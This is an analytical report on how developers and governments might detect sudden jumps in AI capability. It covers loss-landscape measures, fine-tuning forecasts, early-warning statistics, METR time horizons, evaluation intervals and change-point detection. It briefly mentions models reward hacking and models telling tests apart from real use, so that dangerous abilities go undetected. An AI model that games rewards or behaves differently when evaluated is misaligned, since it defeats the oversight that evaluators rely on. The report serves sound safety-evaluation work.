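The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes closest to a general-purpose internal measure, because an analyst can compute it without knowing what the network is learning. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it in terms of the loss landscape, in which every possible setting of the parameters is a location and the loss is the height of the ground. A trained network sits near the bottom of a valley. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the bottom follows, in the simplest case,

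V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the LLC. It measures how fast the usable part of the valley shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter.

Lau and colleagues give two examples with two parameters. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², an ordinary bowl, λ is 1. If it is w₁²w₂⁴, the valley is much flatter and λ is 1/4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the usable area 10,000-fold in the bowl but only tenfold in the flatter valley. A low λ means that many settings work about equally well, so the network is simple in the sense that specifying it takes little precision. If λ rises during training, the network is taking on structure that depends on more exact parameter values, and if λ falls, the network is simplifying.

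Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions, so researchers estimate λ by shaking the network. Starting from a checkpoint, a sampling program repeatedly nudges the parameters at random, while one pull draws them towards lower loss and another back to the starting point. The estimate is

λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss while shaking − loss at the checkpoint)

where *n* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, n / log n is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. A network in a flat valley barely notices the shaking and gets a low estimate.

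There is a theoretical reason to expect λ to change at transitions. In Bayesian statistics, the data favour the region of the landscape with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ log n

ignoring smaller terms. Suppose one solution is simple, and another has a loss 0.01 lower but a λ that is 10 higher. With 5,000 examples, the better fit gains 50 and the extra complexity costs about 85, so the simple solution wins. The balance tips at about 9,100 examples. From there on the complex solution is preferable, and the switch brings a fall in loss and a rise in λ. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, however, and how far the theory describes it remains an open question.

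Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested the idea on a language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ throughout training and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly flattened. This gave five stages, most of which matched changes they identified by other means. The model learned which tokens commonly follow each other, then learned longer common sequences, then formed the two parts of the induction circuit one after the other. Other training runs gave similar stages.

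The result is impressive because the LLC uses no information about induction heads. But the researchers identified the stages in retrospect, by smoothing the curve and then looking for flat places. Someone watching the curve during training could not tell at a flat place whether another stage would follow. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated using the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

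The LLC estimate also depends on how the analyst perturbs the model's weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) lists three settings for language models: the number of examples, the weight given to the loss, and the strength of the pull back to the checkpoint. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the sampler needed tuning to be numerically stable. A company that reports an LLC curve to an auditor would have to report these settings too, because a change in them could look like a change in the model.

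### Fine-tuning small models to predict larger ones

Only one of these methods, described in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), has produced a forecast with a stated range. When a model scores at chance on a task, its score cannot be used to predict when later models will do better. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of the task, makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more examples make it appear in even weaker ones.

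The method turns this into a forecast in four steps:

1. Take several checkpoints that all score near chance on the task when prompted in the ordinary way.
2. Fine-tune each of them on different amounts of task data, down to a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount of data, find the training loss at which scores begin to rise above chance.
4. Fit a curve through those points and extend it to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

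The curve in the last step has the form

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

where *D* is the number of examples, *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, and the other three letters stand for numbers fitted to the data. The researchers used open models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and four benchmarks, among them school mathematics and a broad knowledge exam. On all four, the best prediction came within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability really appeared. In some cases the prediction worked using only models trained with a quarter of the compute that the ability required.

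A forecast that reaches only four times the current compute falls short of the next generation of models if each generation uses about ten times the compute of the last. Such a forecast is more useful within a single training run. Compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens processed, so a checkpoint a quarter of the way through a three-month run has used a quarter of the run's total compute. A forecast made then could give a little over two months' warning, minus the time the fine-tuning takes. This is the best case, since forecasts reached the full fourfold range only some of the time.

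Larger models had also already learned the four benchmark tasks, so the outcomes were known when the forecasts were made. The forecasts are still better evidence than a progress measure worked out afterwards, because they used only data from before the ability appeared. The method also needs training examples. To forecast skill at designing a pathogen, a developer would have to collect several hundred examples of the work and train a model on them, which would create a weaker version of the capability it wants to avoid.

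### Tipping points in lakes and networks

Ecologists have a different approach that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. A lake can stay clear for years as nutrients build up and then suddenly turn murky. According to *Learning from the past* (2024), Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed two general warning signs for such tipping points in 2009. These were rising variance and rising lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between each measurement and the one before it).

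Both signs come from a phenomenon known as critical slowing down. A stable system returns to its usual state after a disturbance, but the closer it gets to certain kinds of tipping point, the more slowly it returns. The simplest model is a series in which each value is a fraction *a* of the last one plus fresh noise:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

With *a* at 0.5, half of any disturbance is gone after one step. With *a* at 0.9, that takes between six and seven steps, so new disturbances pile up on old ones. In the long run the variance *V* must satisfy V = a²V + σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, and therefore

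V = σ² / (1 − a²)

As *a* goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3 to 5.3 times that of the noise. The lag-1 autocorrelation equals *a* in this model, so it rises too. At *a* = 1 the system no longer returns to equilibrium. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) gives the formulas for calculating the variance and autocorrelation from a series of measurements.

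For AI, the series might be the loss on some group of tokens, measured every few minutes. No one appears to have published a test of whether its variance or autocorrelation rises before a neural network acquires an ability. The nearest result is theoretical. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) studies a simple classifier in which a memorising and a generalising solution exchange stability at a critical point. Near that point, the loss landscape has flat directions, and training slows in the way the ecological theory describes. The paper conjectures that grokking in other settings is related to similar critical points.

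*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) offers an account that would make the signals useless. It holds that the network is stuck in a valley until the random noise of training kicks it over the barrier into a better one. The average wait grows exponentially with the batch size (the number of examples per training step) divided by the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). The first valley doesn't have to flatten before the escape, so there may be no slowing down to detect. Outside AI, *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression* (2015) notes a debate about whether the signals work for jumps caused by noise. The attention network analysed by Lavie and colleagues also gives reason to doubt the signals, since its abrupt transition came without a precursor.

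The usefulness of these signals depends on which picture fits real training runs, and nobody knows which one does. Other fields give little reason for confidence. The title of one 2019 study summarizes its result: *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes systems in which variance and autocorrelation fall before a switch. If a transition can follow a rise, a fall or no change in these measures, the signals are hard to use without knowing what kind of transition to expect.

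False alarms are also likely. In the simple series, making the variance of the noise four times as large has almost the same effect on the total variance as moving *a* from 0.5 to 0.9. Developers routinely change the noise by adjusting the learning rate and batch size on a schedule. Autocorrelation is a useful check because more noise leaves it unchanged, but a steady trend raises it by making neighbouring values resemble each other. The loss falls throughout training, so the analyst has to remove that trend first and may remove it badly. Estimates from short series are also imprecise. With 50 measurements and a true value of 0.5, the estimated autocorrelation will often fall anywhere between about 0.26 and 0.74. A developer that watched 1,000 groups of tokens, with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each, would get ten false alarms per check on average.

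One approach is to train a classifier on time series recorded before known transitions, as *Learning from the past* does with data from geology, climate, sociology and cardiology. A developer could produce such series cheaply by training thousands of small networks. No one knows whether the classifier would work on a frontier model.

### When the inside and the outside disagree

Even when an alarm correctly detects internal change, that change can also be a poor guide to ability. In grokking, the mechanism grew gradually while performance jumped. *Crosscoding Through Time* found that in OLMo-1B, another open model, grammar scores mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, while internal activity kept changing up to 3 trillion. An alarm set to detect internal change would have kept going off while the scores changed little.

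Behaviour can also change sharply without a sharp change in any one part. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that a sudden drop in loss matched the formation of induction circuits in a small network on a synthetic task. But Barez and colleagues point out that in such controlled settings many heads can develop gradually, with contributions that add up to an abrupt result. They also describe cases in which an algorithm survives but different components come to implement it, and others in which a network learns to use context and later loses the ability while its loss is still falling. A detector tuned to a mechanism at one checkpoint may therefore fail at a later one, even though the model can still do the task.

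It makes sense for developers to use internal signals to decide when to run behavioural tests. If a model's internals change abruptly, it is worth testing that checkpoint the next day, even if most such tests find nothing. The absence of an internal signal is not a reason to skip a scheduled test.

### What it would take at frontier scale

Very little published work has tested these methods on models near the frontier. The grokking network had one layer. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on networks of up to 100 million parameters, and the largest models in the fine-tuning study had 13 billion. Most of the work also concerns the first stage of training, on raw text, although abilities can change in later stages too. Barez and colleagues mention one study of later training, in which Abahana and others predict reward hacking. This happens when a model finds a way to score well while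 the quality of its work falls. Given one case that went on to reward hacking and one that did not, their predictions rank the two correctly about 82% of the time.

The storage needed depends mainly on what the developer wants to keep. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes per checkpoint, and several times that if the checkpoint must allow training to resume. Induction heads might take half an hour to form in a three-month run. The developer would have to save a checkpoint every six minutes to get five in that time, which over the whole run comes to 21,600 checkpoints and 43 petabytes. Saving this often only at the start of the run would take less storage and still capture induction heads forming, but nobody knows when a dangerous ability would form.

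Recording losses on individual tokens takes much less storage than saving checkpoints. If the losses on a million tokens were measured every six minutes, the records for the whole run would fit in about 43 gigabytes and the measurements would add less than 0.1% to the compute. However, developers can use a saved checkpoint to investigate questions nobody thought of at the time, which they can't do with the loss records. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the last day's checkpoints, about 480 terabytes, and delete them only if the token losses show no abrupt change.

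Estimating the LLC takes more compute. Each sampling step uses about as much as a training step, and the small grokking study used between 400 and 2,000 sampling steps per estimate. For a run of a million training steps, estimates at 100 checkpoints would add between 4% and 20% to the compute, assuming batches of the same size. Smaller batches would reduce this, but a much larger model might need more sampling steps, and there appears to be no published figure for a frontier model.

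Barez and colleagues describe a process in which the developer would first define an acceptable range for a chosen quantity and decide what to do if the quantity leaves it, then monitor the quantity at each checkpoint. If it left the range, the developer would change the data or the training method, or go back to an earlier checkpoint, and then test whether the unwanted ability has gone and stays gone. They report that no published system does all of this at scale. Defining the acceptable range may be the hardest part, since for most dangerous abilities nobody has yet seen what the internal measures look like before the ability appears. Companies may have better private systems, but outsiders would need access to company records to find out.

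## Testing models often enough to catch a jump

Until internal signals work at frontier scale, developers and governments have to rely on capability evaluations to find out what a model can do. A single evaluation describes one model at one time. To monitor for changes, an organisation has to choose tasks that a model would master before it became dangerous, get the best performance it can out of the model, and repeat the tests at set intervals. It also has to act while the results are still some way below the dangerous level.

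### Choosing the tasks

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats capability evaluations as leading indicators, because a model must be able to do research before a company can hand research over to it. The evaluation tasks also need to give early warning, so they should cover the component skills of a dangerous act as well as the act itself.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated computer network, or range, that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. One generation of models completed part of the attack, and the next completed all of it. As with the 50-step answer earlier, a pass-or-fail score hides the partial progress, while a count of completed steps reveals it. If every step has the same chance of working and the first failure ends the attempt, the figures are:

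| Chance that each step works | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 3% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 15 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.98 | 23 | 52% | Under 0.1% |

A model in the top row can already complete the attack about once in 30 attempts, but an evaluator who ran ten would probably see ten failures. The average of nine steps completed per attempt would show that the model could usually get through much of the attack.

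Getting the best performance out of a model, called elicitation, takes time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software to run it with, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. In theory this takes about a day, but equipment breaks, some tasks turn out to be faulty, and reviewers have to check for reward hacking. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

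### How METR measures a time horizon

A score of 70% on a test is a poor indication of how close a model is to a dangerous ability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed a measure that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

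METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The model's chance of completing a task of length *t* is

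p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/β).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon about 49 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes the values from METR's data file. These horizons imply a β of about 0.77, which puts the model's chance of success on the curve at 77% for a one-hour task and 25% for a 20-hour task.

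The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work unattended, and it is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and got results that varied from run to run on the rest. So a horizon shorter than a dangerous task does not prove that the model would fail at it.

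METR changed its tasks and its software in January 2026, and METR (2026) gives the doubling time of the 50% horizon before and after the change:

| Models released | Original suite, 170 tasks | Enlarged suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both suites show faster growth in recent years. But the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth when METR changed its method, although the two sets of models largely overlap. The new suite lowered the estimated time horizon for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes, which makes the line between them steeper. METR also corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, after publishing these figures. Replacing a test partway through a series can create the appearance of acceleration or hide a real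 one, so a monitor should run the old and new tests on the same models, as METR did for 14 models.

Equal ratios on the time-horizon scale also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An alarm that goes off at any tenfold increase would be too sensitive to the first.

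### Working out the interval

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(g/d) during a gap of *g* months between tests. METR estimates a doubling time of a little over four months for models since 2023. The other two columns show how much the horizon would grow if progress sped up.

| Gap between tests | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
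|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |

A test every six months is tolerable at the current pace and useless at the fastest one. The gap is only part of the delay, however. Evaluators need time to run the test, and the company needs time to respond, for example by tightening security or building safeguards. Suppose that the alarm is set at a level *M* times below the dangerous one. The longest safe gap is then

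g = d log₂ M − (time to test + time to respond)

Suppose a company has a fourfold margin and needs half a month for testing and two and a half months to respond. If the horizon doubles every four months, the company can wait five months between tests. If it doubles every two months, the company can wait only one. If it doubles every month, no testing interval is short enough, because capability would grow eightfold during the three months of testing and response. The company would then need a larger margin or a response prepared in advance.

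The margin also has to cover measurement error. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times that. Multiplying the two factors gives a margin of about nine. If 40-hour tasks were the dangerous level, the alarm would have to go off at a measured horizon of a little over four hours. If the estimate turned out to be accurate, the company would have begun its precautions about 13 months before it needed them, a real drawback that a company in a race will be reluctant to accept. This calculation also assumes steady growth, so a jump of the kind described earlier would use up some of the margin at once.

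The companies' first safety frameworks set intervals of roughly this order. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and also every three months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. At the current pace, the horizon grows 1.7 times in three months, which a fourfold margin can absorb. If the horizon doubles every month, it grows eight times in the same period, which is more than that margin. A rule based on compute makes tests more frequent when training speeds up, but it misses any improvement that needs no extra training.

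Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports, but events in 2026 suggest that they can go out of date quickly. In August the company reported that its models were not yet speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. It then gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine the claim. METR's best estimate, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly because of its own AI. The estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But a company that reports twice a year could easily cross such a threshold between reports.

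### Before internal use or before release

How early evaluators test a model matters as much as how often they test. METR's investigation at Anthropic drew on test scores for three internal models that were better than anything available to the public. If staff use a model for three months before its release and evaluators test it only just before release, the evaluators find a new ability three months late, however often the company releases models. During those months, the model may be helping to build its successor, or somebody could steal it.

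Testing before internal use removes that delay, but it is harder to do well because the model may still be changing and the evaluators have had little time to learn how to use it. A sensible arrangement would be to run a short set of tests on checkpoints and before internal use, and the full set before release. If the short tests show a result close to the alarm level, internal use can wait until the full set has been run.

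Outside evaluators are usually even later. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR added it to its public chart on 4 February. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and METR added it on 15 April. Three other recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, were missing when METR updated the page in May. METR warns that it has limited capacity and that nobody should treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. If a government relies on the chart and waits two months for a figure, horizons will have grown by about 40% in the meantime at the current pace.

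### When models outgrow the test

Even a good testing schedule fails if the test runs out of hard tasks, as happened with METR's time horizon measure in 2026. The January suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other times were estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models completed almost every task in it.

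Nearly solved tests can show that a model is good, but they can't set an upper bound on its ability, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Suppose a test suite has ten tasks at the top of its range and a model completes eight of them. Its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. If it completes all ten, the results fit a time horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 200. The interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, runs from about 5 hours to 61.

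On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it obtained three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. The measurements had become unreliable for the strongest models, which are the most important ones to monitor.

METR published a replacement on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two changes. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one of the open-ended tasks, models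 had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

More than six months passed between the May warning and the November update. On the four-month trend, a model's horizon would have tripled in that time. The new tasks also show why replacements are slow to build. People have to score the answers that a program can't, and it is expensive to hire several experts to spend months on the same task to measure how long it takes. A monitor therefore needs to start building the next test while models are still failing most of the current one.

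Saturation can even leave it unclear whether a jump has happened. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, covers a model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. It estimates the model's time horizon when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's horizon is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes, which looks like years of expected progress in a few months. But Astra completes nearly all of the test suite, so the researchers are confident only that its horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour. Even at 8 minutes, Astra would be more than a year ahead of the forecast.

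### Test tasks and real work

The time horizon probably overstates what models do in practice, because METR's tasks are self-contained and most work is not. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside two companies to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, which was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are more than 30 times as long.

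A constant gap would not matter much to someone monitoring for change, since both series would rise together. Naam argues that the gap is widening. In OpenAI's own data, this seems to depend on the success rate used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these percentages gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months, and an 80% horizon that rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is very rough, since it uses just two points for each month and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, but the difference in growth between the two horizons is large.

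METR's own results contain a similar split. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon rose by a factor of 2.4, from 4.9 to 12 hours, when the trend would predict a factor of about 1.5. The 80% horizon rose by a factor of 1.4, from 49 to 70 minutes. An alarm based on the 50% horizon might have gone off, but one based on the 80% horizon would not have. Which number matters more depends on the danger. The 50% horizon (or an even lower success rate) is the better guide when an attacker can retry freely. The 80% horizon is more informative for a company considering letting a model run its experiments without supervision.

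### One model, two scores

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and information and manages what stays in its context. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

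If an evaluator had tested the previous model with the first harness and Astra with the second, 37 points of the apparent jump would have come from the change of harness. An evaluator who used only the standard harness would have missed most of the remaining capability, which a customer or an attacker could reach with the better one. Evaluators therefore need a fixed harness to compare successive models and the best available harness to decide whether a model is dangerous.

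Smaller differences of this kind are common. When METR moved to new evaluation software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. The estimated horizon of o3, an OpenAI model, was 94 minutes under the old software and 78 under the new. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the estimate fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Both models scored significantly higher under the old software, and METR thinks they performed slightly better with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 minutes to 164, though that difference could be chance.

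A model can also score low because it behaves differently in tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

### Gains without a new model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three ways a model's abilities can grow after training ends. Most testing schedules are based on the assumption that those abilities are fixed by then.

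The first is to spend more computing power on each answer, so that the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts and combines them. With one such technique, an open model with only 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

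Better tools and surrounding software can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Building such a system takes skill, but it costs far less than training a model, and once the method is known, anyone can copy it.

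The third source of gains is material the developer doesn't have, such as classified data on software flaws or a government's knowledge of nuclear physics. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. The gain from secret data is hard to estimate because the people who could measure it can't easily share their results.

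All of these gains apply even to models already in use. If the developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the model when somebody finds a way to make it more dangerous. Models that keep learning after release, which are still rare, would make the problem worse, because the version in use would soon differ from the one that evaluators tested.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the absolute limit of what the model can do. An evaluator might, for example, test for the most that an attacker with $10,000 and a month could achieve. The result is easier to interpret, but it can go out of date even if the model does not change. If the price of running the model falls to a tenth, the same attacker can afford ten times as many attempts, so the evaluator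 has to repeat the test. The evaluator also has to repeat it when a new harness clearly beats the one used in the last test. For models that are already public, a monitor would have to watch for such changes continuously and keep the old tests ready to run again.

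## Telling a real acceleration from noise

A model that scores well above the trend may be a sign that progress has sped up, or it may just be unusually good or happen to suit the tests. Telling these apart takes a long series of comparable scores, which a single test rarely provides because models approach the maximum score within a few years. Analysts therefore combine many tests into an index and use statistics to decide whether the index has departed from its earlier trend.

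### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from nearly 40 benchmarks, partly to make changes in the pace of progress visible. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(C − D)])

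where α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

This makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. A third model scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. The third model is one unit above the easy test and one unit below the hard test, so the two tests, and therefore the old and new models, are two units apart.

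Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. Only differences between models are meaningful, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses no release dates, so the steady rise in the best scores is a finding rather than a product of the method. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI puts that rise at 14 points a year since September 2024.

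A single score hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. An index with more coding tests would therefore rank Claude models higher.

Equal steps on the ECI may also not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. If a point represents a larger gain at the top of the scale than at the bottom, a straight line on the chart could hide an acceleration. But stretching a scale smoothly can only bend a line gradually, so a sudden change of slope is better evidence of a real acceleration than a gentle curve, as long as there are enough data to tell the two apart.

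### Finding a break

Change-point detection covers statistical methods for deciding whether and when a series has left its earlier trend. An analyst who has the whole series can pick a possible date for the break, fit one straight line before it and another after it, and add up the squared distances between the lines and the data. The analyst repeats this for many dates and keeps the one with the smallest total. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst also has to check that the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

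A monitor has to decide after each new reading, when few data from after the break exist. The simplest rule is to extend the old trend and raise an alarm when a reading is more than a set distance above it. This rule looks at each reading alone, so five moderately high readings in a row count for nothing. The cumulative-sum rule, which comes from factory quality control, adds them up:

1. Fit the old trend and freeze it, so that new readings can't pull it upwards.
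2. Work out how far each new reading lies above the trend.
3. Subtract an allowance for ordinary scatter, often half a standard deviation.
4. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total passes a fixed limit.

In both rules, a lower limit shortens the detection delay, the time between a real change and the alarm, but causes more false alarms.

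### A worked example

In this illustrative example, an index rises by 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, and a monitor gets one reading a month. The readings scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the monthly errors are independent. Then the pace doubles to 2.5 points a month, so the index rises a further 1.25 points above the old trend each month.

An alarm set 3 points (two standard deviations) above the old trend goes off after about 3 / 1.25 = 2.4 months. Scatter alone puts about 2.3% of readings that high, so there is a false alarm roughly every 44 months.

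| Alarm level | Delay if the pace doubles | False alarms, one indicator | False alarms, 20 independent indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations (3 points) | 2.4 months | Every 44 months | About every 2 months |
| 3 standard deviations (4.5 points) | 3.6 months | Every 62 years | About every 3 years |

The delays are how long the index would take to reach the alarm level without scatter. With scatter and one reading at the end of each month, the average delays are slightly longer, at 2.6 and 3.8 months.

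For a single indicator, raising the alarm threshold from two standard deviations to three delays detection by 1.2 months and removes nearly all the false alarms. How useful that is depends on how often the pace really doubles. If it doubles once in ten years, about three quarters of the alarms at two standard deviations will be false, compared with one in seven at three.

The cumulative-sum rule can be set to give false alarms about as rarely as the three-standard-deviation rule. With an allowance of 0.75 points and a limit of 7 points, it gives a false alarm about once every 56 years. When the pace doubles, the running total (ignoring scatter) goes from 0.5 to 2.25, 5.25 and 9.5, and the alarm comes in the fourth month, no sooner than under the simpler rule. The cumulative-sum rule detects smaller changes sooner. If the pace rises by a quarter, it raises the alarm in month 9, compared with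 month 15 for the simpler rule.

If an alarm is raised whenever any one of twenty indicators crosses a threshold of two standard deviations, there will be a false alarm about every two months. Requiring at least three of the twenty to cross it in the same month reduces false alarms to about one every eight years. An acceleration that affected all twenty would still trigger the alarm within two months. Real indicators would perform less well, because they measure the same few models with overlapping tests and their errors tend to occur together.

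Ho and colleagues tested a detector on simulated data. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, sped up the models' progress at a known date, and had a program look for the best-fitting break in the trend. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break was steep enough compared with the slope before it. With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the program detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. An eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the acceleration made little difference.

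The delay is close to the one in the worked example, but the false-alarm rate is much higher. On average, 38% of the simulations without an acceleration produced a false alarm, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Ho and colleagues call their detection rule ad hoc and recommend it for flagging cases that need more investigation.

### Why real scores are harder to read

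The worked example has a new reading every month, but the real frontier moves only when a model beats all earlier ones. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, 13 reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) set records between September 2024 and June 2026. That is one about every seven and a half weeks, and two of the gaps lasted more than three months. Using only record holders also favours models whose measurement errors happened to raise their scores.

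The scatter is also wider than in the example. Epoch AI publishes a range that should contain the next record score 90% of the time. In June 2026 the upper edge of that range was about 5 points above the trend, and the range widens further into the future. If the pace had doubled that month, the frontier would have needed about five months to pass the upper edge, twice as long as in the example. Someone would then have had to release a record model and test it on enough benchmarks to give it a score.

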